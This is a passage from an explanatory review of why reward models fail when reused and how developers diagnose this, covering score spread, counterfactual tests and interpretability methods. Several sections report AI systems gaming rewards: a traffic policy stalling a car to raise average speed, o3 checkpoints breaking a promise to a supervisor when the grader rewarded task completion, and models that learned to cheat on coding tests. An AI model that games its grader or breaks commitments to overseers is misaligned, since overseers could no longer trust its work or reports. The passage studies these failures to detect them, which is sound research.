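When the spread of scores is too small, the learned score and the true quality both rise slowly, while a control run on the true reward makes normal progress. The developer can check for this by sampling several responses per prompt from the starting policy and comparing the spread of their scores with the spread for a policy that learned well from the same reward model. Best-of-N depends on the order of the scores, not the gaps between them, so if it works well on the starting policy's responses but reinforcement learning barely improves the policy, low spread is a likely cause. Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models showed roughly this pattern, so low spread may have contributed to their poor PPO results. Missing coverage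 can also stall a run, as it may have done in HalfCheetah, but then the reward model would also rank the policy's early behaviour inaccurately.

### A policy that searches harder or aims at the score

An error in a reward model does harm only when the policy produces outputs that trigger it. A stronger policy can trigger more of these errors, so a reward model that trained one policy well may fail with its successor even if nothing else changes.

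Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, showed this with hand-written rewards. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks (traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and trained policies of different sizes on them. For five of the nine, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a particular policy size.

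In one traffic task, the policy controlled a car that was joining a motorway. The true goal was a short average journey time, but the reward measured average speed. Small policies merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road. Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and all 20 travel at 25 metres per second after a merge. If the joining car stays on the slip road, the others can travel at 30, which raises the average speed and therefore the reward to 28.5, even though the stopped car never arrives. A developer who had tested this reward only on small policies would have seen nothing wrong.

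Longer training, finer control over actions and better observations also lowered the true reward in some of the tasks. But greater capability did not lower the true reward under the other four flawed rewards. In the Atari game, larger policies that were rewarded for surviving without shooting flew more skilfully and also scored more points. Language models may also behave differently, since policy size had little effect on the turning point in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

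Pan and colleagues' policies found the flaws by trial and error, but current language models can also reason about how a grader will score their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions unless what the grader rewards conflicts with those intentions.

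To create a conflict, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that favoured one behaviour and company leaders who favoured the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If the copies behave differently, the direction of the difference shows whose preference has more influence. The documents have to cover both sides because a model told only about the grader might assume users want the same thing.

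Højmark and colleagues applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. One task required the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but completing the task meant using it. When the documents described a grader that rewarded completing tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, a late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time. When the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders wanted tasks completed, it did so 9% of the time. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two checkpoints.

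Averaged over 14 tests, the grader's influence over neutral choices of coding style also grew across four checkpoints. The effect of conflicts between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed much less, which makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents. Results were similar for models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. The original gpt-oss-120b, an open model, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86.

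The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The documents described automatic code graders, not learned reward models, so the results bear only indirectly on reusing a reward model. A policy that tries to work out what its grader rewards might find an error in a reused reward model that earlier policies never came across, and correcting that error would not stop the policy from trying to work out what its grader rewards.

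A developer can check whether the policy's strength is responsible by training a weaker policy on the same frozen reward model, or by inspecting earlier checkpoints of the strong one. If the weaker policy does well, the reward model has an error that affects only outputs the stronger policy produces. Reward-seeking is harder to detect. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt isn't reliable because models sometimes recognise this as a test and respond accordingly, so Højmark and colleagues used fine-tuning instead.

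### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can act in the same run. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length may do little harm until a stronger policy writes responses longer than any in its training data. The error then involves a misleading cue, missing coverage and a stronger policy, so finding one cause doesn't rule out the others. Developers can start by measuring the spread of the scores and comparing the new behaviour with the training data, since neither requires new training.

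| Cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | The learned score is high for bad behaviour unlike the training data, and reward models with different seeds disagree about it | Label some of the new behaviour and retrain the reward model |
| Several rewards fit the data | New policies succeed in the old environment and fail in the new one | Train policies in both environments |
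| Misleading cue | One feature keeps growing while quality stalls, and reward models with different seeds agree on the wrong score | Test on writers or labellers entirely absent from the training data |
| Implicit reward model | Scores change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't | Train a reward head on the same language model and pairs |
| Too little spread | The learned score and true quality both rise slowly, although the ranking is good | Measure the spread on the policy's own responses, and try best-of-N |
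| Stronger policy | A weaker policy or an earlier checkpoint does well on the same reward model | Compare policies of different strengths |
| Reward-seeking policy | Behaviour follows the grader's preferences when they conflict with the developers' | Fine-tune two copies on documents with opposite claims about the grader |

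## Testing the reward model on altered inputs

Comparing a new policy's behaviour with the training data can suggest that a reward model relies on a misleading cue, but not which cue. To find out, a developer can guess which feature drives the score, change only that feature, and measure how much the score changes. Researchers call the altered version a counterfactual input. The test needs only inputs and scores, so developers can use it without understanding the network's internals.

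### A reward model that looked for a missing goal

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied this approach to reward models for simple games. They trained the models directly on the true reward, using moves by an expert policy. This should be easier than learning from people's comparisons, which are noisier.

In the first environment, an agent moves around an 11 × 11 grid towards a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent reaches and covers the block, and 0 otherwise. The reward model receives two greyscale images, one from before the move and one from after it. The game's own code uses the first image to locate the goal and the second to check whether the agent now covers it.

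The researchers computed saliency maps, which show how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker. Almost all of the sensitivity was in the second image, so the reward model could not be following the game's rule. They guessed that it gave 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 when one was. This shortcut would get every ordinary move right, because an agent that covers the goal also hides it.

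Ordinary moves can't distinguish the shortcut from the real rule, so the researchers built transitions by hand that never occur in the game.

| Hand-made transition | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Agent reaches one of two goal blocks | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Agent reaches one of many goal blocks | 1 | Negative |

The first two results confirm the guess, and the third refines it. The model apparently lowers the score for visible goal blocks instead of adding a reward when there are none. The saliency maps couldn't have shown this, because they show which parts of the input the score is sensitive to, but not how the model uses them.

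### When the score changes but the policy doesn't

When Michaud and colleagues trained new policies on the reward model from that table, in a grid with goals in both corners, the policies earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. The model's scores in that grid were wrong, at about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 everywhere else, but reaching a goal still scored highest, which was enough to teach the right behaviour. A developer who saw the table would probably have thrown the model away.

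The same reward model would fail badly in a grid where touching one object removed all the goal blocks. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object, and its true return would be 0. Whether the shortcut does harm therefore depends on what a policy can do in the new environment.

The researchers found a similar pattern in two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest, when they blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded how much the reward model's score changed. The ball's position mattered most in Breakout, and the display of the player's points mattered most in Seaquest. Seaquest updates this display at the moment the player scores, so the reward model only had to detect that some pixels had changed. Breakout updates its display one step too late for the reward model to use this shortcut.

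Removing the display from both games left the Breakout model's output unchanged but made the Seaquest model's output much noisier. The table shows the true returns of policies trained for 10 million steps.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, display shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout, display removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest, display shown | 1,746 | 712 |
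| Seaquest, display removed | 934 | 540 |

Without the display, the policy trained on the Seaquest reward model still scored 540, compared with 934 for the true reward. Removing the display reduced the return of policies trained on learned rewards by 24% in Seaquest and 37% in Breakout, although only the Seaquest model's output had changed. Returns also fell for policies trained on the true reward, which a reward model can't have caused. The table gives one figure per condition with no measure of spread, so chance may explain some of these differences.

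A large change in score doesn't always indicate a problem. Michaud and colleagues explain that saliency methods treat all changes in output as equally important, even those, such as a change of scale, that don't affect which policy is best. They suggest that a measure like EPIC, which ignores such changes, could be a starting point for better methods. The tests can also miss problems. Even with the display shown, policies trained on the learned rewards earned only about 40% of the return of those trained on the true reward, and the saliency maps don't explain why.

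When altering a prompt changes a reward model's scores, the change may be a false alarm, because a language model policy chooses the response but not the prompt. If the altered detail raises the scores of all responses equally, training is unaffected, but if it raises some more than others, the policy can learn to answer differently. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reports a case of the second kind, in which reinforcement learning made models more helpful but also more likely to respond differently when irrelevant demographic information in the prompt changed. The study attributes this partly to the reward model's own reaction to those cues.

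### Building a matched pair for length

Suppose a developer suspects that a reward model favours long answers. Comparing the average scores of long and short answers in a dataset won't show whether length itself raises the score, because the long answers may also have more facts, fewer typos or better formatting.

A better test starts from one answer and lengthens it without adding information. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user asks how accurate an updated model will be. The short answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The long answer adds a second sentence that repeats the figure in other words. Nobody has a reason to prefer the longer answer, so a higher score for it suggests that the reward model rewards length.

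In a carelessly made pair, the longer answer might instead add that the user can be 80–90% confident in the figure. This is a new claim, so a higher score could come from a preference for precise-sounding caveats, which He and colleagues list as a separate cue.

One pair of answers proves little, and writing hundreds by hand is slow, so researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite existing answers. But language models also change things they were told to leave alone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this with a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for a 2-point penalty for starting with a vowel.

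They fix this by rewriting twice. They had GPT-4o turn the new version back into one that started with a vowel, then compared the two rewrites and ignored the original. Both rewrites had correct spelling and scored −5.6, so the apparent penalty disappeared. Across the whole experiment, as the researchers added more typos, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero, while the estimate from a single rewrite moved further away from it.

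The same correction matters for length. In one of their examples, a reward model scored a short, untidy list of the advantages of solid-state drives at 0.1339 and a longer rewrite at 0.1735. This would suggest that the extra length added about 0.040, but the rewrite was also tidier. When GPT-4o shortened the rewrite, the score fell only to 0.1633. The two tidy versions differ by about 0.010, a quarter of the first estimate.

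Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen length examples from this collection. When each original is compared with its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer one scores higher in five of the eight, by 0.002 on average. Eight examples are too few to measure the effect, but they match the study's wider finding that simple comparisons greatly overstated the effect of length in several leading reward models.

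The correction works if GPT-4o makes the same side changes in both directions and their effect on the reward model's score doesn't depend on length. The first condition may be hard to meet when changing length, because a model told to lengthen a text often adds facts, and shortening it removes them again. For instance, the longer text about drives explained points that the original only listed. A developer should therefore read a sample of the rewrites and state in the instructions what must stay fixed. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which tests for a preference for vague answers, has the opposite problem, since changing how precise an answer is can also change its length. It therefore tells the rewriter to keep the precise version about as long as the vague one.

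A preference for length can still be real. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases involving length, overconfidence, sycophancy and answer order in five strong reward models.

### How often a plausible guess is wrong

When a developer has no particular feature in mind to test, a language model can suggest some. He et al. trained one to propose features that might explain why a reward model scored one response above another, such as "breaks the solution into steps". They tested each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. A feature passed only if adding it raised the score and removing it lowered the score.

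For one reward model, GPT-4o's explanations passed 36% of the time, and those of an explainer trained on earlier test results passed 48% of the time. If the scores had moved at random, about 25% would have passed. So more than half the time, either the trained explainer's account was wrong or the rewrite failed to isolate what it described. Its explanations passed the "add" test 65% of the time, so a developer who ran only that test would have accepted many that failed the other one.

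The researchers also used 50 response pairs to list six suspicious cues for another reward model, including padding, polished wording and repeating the user's details back to them. An explanation that passes the test still covers only the pair it was tested on, and the changes in score don't show whether a policy would learn to exploit the feature.

### Scoring every one-word answer

If the answers are short enough, a developer can score every possible one and form hypotheses afterwards. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment that a language model processes as a unit. The reward models built on Google's Gemma 2 have about 256,000 tokens, and those built on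 Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000.

Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "love" and "wonder", while the Llama-based one gave its highest scores to "freedom". The Gemma-based model's lowest scores went mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model's went mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups.

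The researchers then compared the reward models with volunteers on a website called EloEverything, who had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of topics from Wikipedia. On average, a reward model's ranking of these topics had a Kendall correlation of 0.29 with the volunteers' ranking, which means that the two agreed on the order of about 64% of pairs. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%. Out of more than 7,000 topics, "Black people" ranked around 200th for the volunteers but around 6,600th for the average reward model. Christian and colleagues suspect that the low ranking is a side effect of training for harmlessness, in which such terms often appear in rejected responses. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the volunteers weren't a representative sample and saw pictures that the reward models didn't.

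When the researchers changed "best" to "worst" in the prompt, many tokens scored badly on both versions, and a few, such as "depends", scored well on both. The ranking would have reversed if the models had treated the two words as simple opposites. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, this effect was statistically significant in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suggest that the reward models inherit it from the language models they were built on, which learned to predict common words.

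Most of the answers a policy can write are longer than one token. When the researchers searched for longer answers to the original prompt, they found one for the Gemma-based model that scored 9.4, compared with 4.6 for the best single token. It was the word "LIFE" with some formatting marks. The researchers didn't train policies on any of these reward models, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model could keep a policy from giving such odd answers.

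### What reward models inherit from their starting models

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) followed up on the contrast between "love" and "freedom" in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They repeated the test with 54 prompts and a word list that psychologists use to distinguish agency (success, freedom, ability) from communion (love, family, friendship). On positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. On average, the ten best tokens for Gemma-based models included five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.7 and 2.3 for Llama-based models.

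The Llama and Gemma language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to these words before they were turned into reward models. To check that the starting model was responsible, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data with the same settings. The gap was widest early in training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through.

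The gap between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma largely disappeared with about 100,000 preference pairs or more, but models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both at that point. Another developer's Llama- and Gemma-based models still differed greatly from each other after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve more of the starting model.

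Retraining a reward model from a different language model may therefore change its values, even if the labels stay the same. This probably doesn't explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models gave poor results in PPO, because those reward models and the Tulu policy were built from the same pretrained model. The follow-up also tested only one-word answers and trained no policies.

### Looking for patterns in a dataset's errors

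The tests described so far start from a prompt or a feature. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) started from a reward model's mistakes. It used Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness, and a small OpenAssistant reward model before and after training on that dataset.

GPT-4 labelled the responses for 19 features, of which two, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the intended ones. The researchers then fitted each score as

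score = prompt effect + sum of β for each feature present.

Each β estimates how many points a feature adds when the other listed features stay the same. The β for harmlessness rose from −0.85 before training to 2.09 after, while the β for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Both changes were in the intended direction, but the trained reward model still gave some reward for eloquence.

Even after training on these pairs, the reward model disagreed with the human label on 26% of them. This includes 18% where it had also disagreed before training and 8% where it had agreed. Many of these disagreements may not be the reward model's mistakes. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with it both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed both times. The two responses were also often so alike that GPT-4 found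 no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness.

The regression has the same weakness as comparing long and short answers in a dataset. If eloquent responses also tend to be better organised, and organisation isn't on the list of features, the β for eloquence will include the effect of organisation. Revel and colleagues therefore added a rewriting test, in which a language model changed the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while preserving their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the labels fell from 74% to 71%.

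Of the five features the researchers examined, only positivity had a statistically clear effect. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the preferred response became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected response became more positive. Either increase would turn a 10% risk into about 11%, so positivity had a real but weak effect on this reward model. A policy that became much more cheerful than anything in the dataset could still gain more from positivity than these mild rewrites suggest. The results also depend on GPT-4's labels, some of which changed when the researchers used a different language model.

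### Rewording both responses

A sound reward model should also keep its preferences when a new policy says the same thing in different words. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *reWordBench* by altering pairs from the original RewardBench in 28 ways, including paraphrasing the text, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation, and wrapping prompts and responses in quotation marks. Most changes applied equally to both responses, so the better one should still have scored higher. A change that moves both scores by the same amount doesn't count as an error, which avoids some false alarms.

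All ten reward models lost accuracy, and some did worse than guessing. The most accurate of the seven ordinary reward models lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

In the benchmark's mathematics questions, every correct solution put the final answer in a box, and every wrong one put it under an "Answer" heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, a reward model's accuracy could drop from over 95% to 73%. High scores on the original questions therefore depended partly on the format.

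Some of the changes were deliberately hostile and don't resemble what a new policy would write. For example, one added the comment "bad" to every line of correct code and "good" to every line of wrong code. Others, including the automatic paraphrases, may have altered the meaning slightly. A developer who wants to predict a transfer failure should give more weight to the paraphrases and format changes than to the average over all 28.

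To see whether this fragility affects outputs, Wu and colleagues trained two reward models on the same data, one normally and one with an extra penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table shows the accuracy of each.

| Type of question | Normal, original pairs | Normal, altered pairs | With penalty, original pairs | With penalty, altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
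| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The model with the penalty did worse on every set of original pairs, so a developer choosing by the standard benchmark would have rejected it. It did better on the altered pairs in every category except safety. In safety, its accuracy fell by less than the other model's, but only because it had started lower. A small drop doesn't prove that a reward model is good, since one that gave every response the same score would be perfectly consistent but useless.

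Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses and, in a separate test, chose examples for further training of the policy. In both tests, a language model judge preferred the results from the reward model with the penalty, in up to 59% of comparisons. Greater consistency on altered inputs thus went together with better outputs in these tests. But neither method is reinforcement learning, so the advantage could be larger or smaller in a full training run.

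## Examining the reward model's internal representations

Testing a reward model on altered inputs shows only the effects of features that a developer thinks to alter. A developer with the model's weights can also inspect the intermediate values it computes before producing a score. The last step of that computation is simple enough to do by hand, but it is harder to establish whether anything inside the network explains a failure or would have predicted it.

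### How a score splits into parts

An explicit reward model turns its last hidden state, h, into a score with the formula

r = w · h + b.

The vector w holds the reward head's weights, and b is a constant that cancels out in comparisons between two responses. Suppose the hidden state has only two numbers, one that rises with accuracy and one that rises with length. Let w be (2, 0.5) and b be 0.

| Response | Hidden state | Points from accuracy | Points from length | Score |
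|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise and accurate | (1.5, 2) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Padded and less accurate | (1, 5) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The padded answer loses 1 point on accuracy but gains 1.5 on length, so it scores 0.5 higher overall. In this case, splitting the score into accuracy and length fully explains the reward model's mistake.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely stands for one concept. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are combinations of many numbers. If the hidden state is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ for two directions d₁ and d₂, then

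r = a₁(w · d₁) + a₂(w · d₂) + b.

The parts always add up to the score, but their sizes depend on which directions one chooses. Suppose that accuracy still corresponds to (1, 0) but length really corresponds to (0.6, 0.8). The concise answer's hidden state is 2.5 times the length direction, so all 4 points now come from length. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, so a developer needs separate evidence that a direction represents the property it is named after.

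Some changes in the hidden state have no effect on the score. Moving from (1.5, 2) to (1, 4) leaves the score at 4, because the change in the first coordinate lowers it by 1 and the change in the second raises it by 1. A property can therefore be clearly visible in the hidden state without affecting the reward head's output.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and patching

A linear probe tests whether the hidden state contains a particular piece of information. Researchers freeze the reward model, collect its hidden states for texts with known labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and train a linear classifier to predict the label from the hidden state. If the classifier does well on new texts, the information is there, but the score may not depend on it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, urge care about what one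 can conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. (Developers can also use a probe's direction for repair, by projecting it out of the hidden state.)

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labels. It is a second network that converts the hidden state into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text, and then rebuilds the hidden state from the few active ones:

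h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant.

Here fᵢ is the strength of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Training reduces the reconstruction error while limiting how many features can be active at once. Each feature contributes fᵢ(w · dᵢ) to the score, so a feature with strength 3 and a product w · dᵢ of 0.4 adds 1.2 points. After training, a person or a language model names each feature by describing what the texts that activate it have in common. The reconstructed hidden state is only approximate. Barez and colleagues list other problems, including features that never activate and features that change with the autoencoder's training seed.

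Activation patching tests whether an internal component causally affects the reward model's score. Researchers run the model on both responses in a preference pair and save every component's output. They then run it again on the preferred response, but replace one component's output with the output saved from the rejected response and let the rest of the network compute as usual. If the score drops sharply, the score depended on what that component had computed for the preferred response.

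### Large contributions with little effect

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library that adapts these tools to reward models. In most reward models, the language model's hidden state is a running sum of its components' outputs. Each layer adds the output of an attention component, which brings in information from earlier words, and the output of an MLP component, a small network that processes each position separately. Multiplying each output by w therefore gives that component's contribution to the score.

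Nadaf studied two open reward models on about 695 preference pairs from RewardBench. One was a Llama-based Skywork model, and the other was ArmoRM, which combines 19 labelled scores into one. Each has 32 layers, and so 64 components. In both models, the last layer's MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in each of three categories. In the Skywork model, the gap between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. Judging by these contributions, the preference seems to arise in the last few layers.

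Patching highlighted different components from those with the largest contributions. The table shows the rank correlation between the size of each component's contribution and how much the score changed when Nadaf patched that component. A value of 1 would mean that both methods rank the components identically.

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
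| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair, the MLPs in the last three layers of the Skywork model were the three largest contributors, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the MLPs in the first two layers had the largest effects, at 30.31 and 11.53 points.

Contribution and effect can differ because components depend on each other. Suppose component A detects a factual error but adds nothing along w. Component B uses A's output and adds 3 points. If B fails, a backup component C adds 2.5 points instead. By contribution, B accounts for all 3 points and A for none. But patching A so that it no longer detects the error removes all 3 points, while patching B removes only 0.5. Nadaf gives this kind of redundancy as the main reason for the mismatch.

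Compensation by later components can't be the whole explanation, though, because only a normalisation step and the reward head follow the last MLP, and neither could compensate for a change in its output. The last MLP may have contributed about the same amount to both responses, in which case swapping its outputs would change little. The two responses may also have had different lengths, so that the MLP's outputs for them didn't line up word for word.

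The largest effects are hard to interpret too. The average gap between the preferred and rejected helpfulness responses was 6.4 points, so a 30-point change from patching one component is much larger than the change expected from replacing the whole response. Mixing the internal outputs of two texts can put the network in a state that no real text would produce, a risk Nadaf acknowledges.

The six correlations also come from only three pairs, which are not a representative sample. Patching every component took about 30 minutes per pair, and Nadaf did it only for the first pair in each category. The correlations are enough to show that a large contribution doesn't guarantee a large effect, but not to establish how often the two diverge.

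Nadaf also tested whether directions named after concepts affect the score. For each of six concepts, including confidence, hedging and verbosity, the library derived a direction from contrasting texts and added it to the hidden state. In the Skywork model, all six directions raised the score. Adding one unit of confidence raised it by 0.77 and one unit of hedging by 0.71, even though the two concepts are roughly opposites. The two directions probably share something that neither name describes.

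This test adds less causal evidence than it seems to. For all six concepts, the change in score was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the cosine of the angle between the direction and w. Adding the directions just before the reward head would produce such a constant ratio automatically, because r = w · h. When Nadaf tested actual texts, the Skywork model gave lower scores to the more confident and the longer versions. That comparison used only two or three pairs per feature, so it isn't conclusive, but it is a reason to test the directions further before trusting their names.

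### Reward models built on sparse features

If the later layers make contributions hard to interpret, one option is to remove them. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, did this with a design called SARM. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using 50 million text sequences. They then discarded all the later layers and attached a reward head directly to the features:

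r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. For a model with 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, their settings give 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. They froze the autoencoder and trained the remaining layers and the reward head on about 80,000 ordinary preference pairs.

The score is computed directly from the features, so setting a feature to zero removes exactly that feature's contribution. This avoids the mismatch that Nadaf found, at least for the final step. It doesn't show why the earlier layers activated the feature or whether the feature's name is accurate.

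To name the features, Zhang and colleagues ran SARM on a separate benchmark and gave GPT-4o the texts that activated each one. GPT-4o described feature 58353, which has a positive weight, as calculations and programming. One of the texts that activated it ends with the number 247 in a box as the final answer, so the feature might respond to careful calculation or only to the format of a worked solution. The difference matters because the reward models that Wu and colleagues tested lost accuracy on mathematics when the boxes were moved to the wrong answers. The autoencoder has provided a good hypothesis to test, but it hasn't explained a failure. A developer could test the hypothesis by removing the box or making the calculation wrong, and checking whether the feature stays active.

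In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used sparse features to train a reward model from few labels. They ran a frozen language model on preferred and rejected responses and compared how often each feature was active in the two groups. A feature active in 60% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones would get a separation score of 0.4. They kept the 128 features most skewed towards preferred responses and the 128 most skewed towards rejected ones. They then measured how far each hidden state pointed along the directions of those 256 features, and trained a small network to turn the measurements into a score.

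With 1,000 labelled examples and the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, SparseRM was the most accurate of five reward models on questions about truthfulness and beat most of the others on two safety datasets. It had only 0.13 million trainable parameters, compared with 39 to 108 million for the others, so most of the information needed to rank these responses was already in the language model.

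SparseRM's selection rule doesn't screen out misleading cues. If the preferred responses in the dataset are usually longer, features that respond to length will get high separation scores. A developer could examine the 256 selected features for suspicious cues, which is easier than examining tens of thousands. But the small network can combine features nonlinearly, so a suspicious feature isn't necessarily responsible for a particular wrong score.

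### Whether labelled qualities match what the model learned

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MRMBench to test whether a reward model can recognise six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they froze the reward model, trained a linear probe on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses, and tested the probe on about 1,000 others.

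The best reward model averaged 79.6% on the easier version, which has two labels per task. It scored 90.9% on harmlessness but only 71.1% on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences but struggle to represent all of these qualities at once.

Some of the high probe scores may not reflect what the reward models learned. Probes on five different reward models, from 2 to 8 billion parameters, all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and two scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness. Probes that had learned only to predict the most common label could produce identical scores like these, so each score should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing that label. Another useful control would be a probe trained on the language model before reward training, which would show how much the preference data added.

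Wang and colleagues also propose a way to identify the qualities a score relies on. They group the hidden states of labelled responses into clusters for each quality, then measure the distance from a new response's hidden state to each cluster centre. They interpret a short distance as a sign that the score relies on that quality, but the distance measures only similarity. In the two-number example, the hidden states (1.5, 2) and (1, 4) receive the same score but could be at very different distances from a cluster centre. To show reliance, a researcher would have to change the hidden state and see the score change.

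ArmoRM is built to compute 19 separate named scores, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and a further network sets each score's weight for a given prompt. An informal analysis from 2026 tested whether the scores match their names. It first used 800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. It then used pairs from HelpSteer2, where people rated responses on several qualities, and selected those that differed mainly in one quality. The table shows how often each of five scores favoured the response that people had preferred or rated higher.

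| ArmoRM score | Anthropic's general preferences | Pairs that differ mainly in the named quality |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |

The first column alone can't show that the labels are meaningless, because a verbosity score can measure verbosity perfectly and still disagree with people's choices if people prefer shorter answers. Similarly, where people were choosing the less harmful response, a refusal could win despite being less helpful. The second column is a fairer test of the labels. It strongly supports the verbosity label, which had 200 pairs, but the complexity result comes from only 35.

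The other labels are less convincing. On pairs that differed mainly in helpfulness, several other scores predicted the more helpful response more often than the helpfulness score did, and one did so 72% of the time. The helpfulness and correctness scores also ranked 1,600 responses almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.94.

Scores can be correlated in this way even if they use different directions. ArmoRM's 19 weight vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, and overlap between them explained only 28% of the variation in how strongly the scores were correlated. Suppose one score has weights (1, 0) and another has weights (0, 1). If every hidden state lies on the diagonal, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2), the two scores will always be equal. But a new policy might write a response with the hidden state (3, 0), which would score 3 on the first and 0 on the second. Labelled scores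 that look redundant on familiar text could therefore disagree in a new run, and the total would then depend on how ArmoRM weighted them. The analysis didn't include a training run, so it didn't test whether this happens.

### InfoRM: compressing the hidden state

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang et al., 2024) is based on the idea that a reward model's hidden state contains many details unrelated to people's preferences, and that the model may learn to rely on them. The reward model is therefore trained to compress its hidden state, keeping only what helps predict the labels. Responses that exploit the reward model tend to lie far from ordinary ones in this compressed space, so outliers can serve as a warning during training.

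The objective uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let X be the responses, Y the label and S the compressed representation. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y).

The first term rewards a representation that predicts the label. The second penalises information about the responses beyond what the label conveys, and β sets the strength of that penalty.

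Neither quantity is practical to compute exactly, so InfoRM uses an approximation. For each response, the network outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each of 128 or 256 values, and then draws each value at random around its mean. A small second network turns these values into a score. Training maximises

ln P(preferred response wins) − β × (KL for the preferred response + KL for the rejected response),

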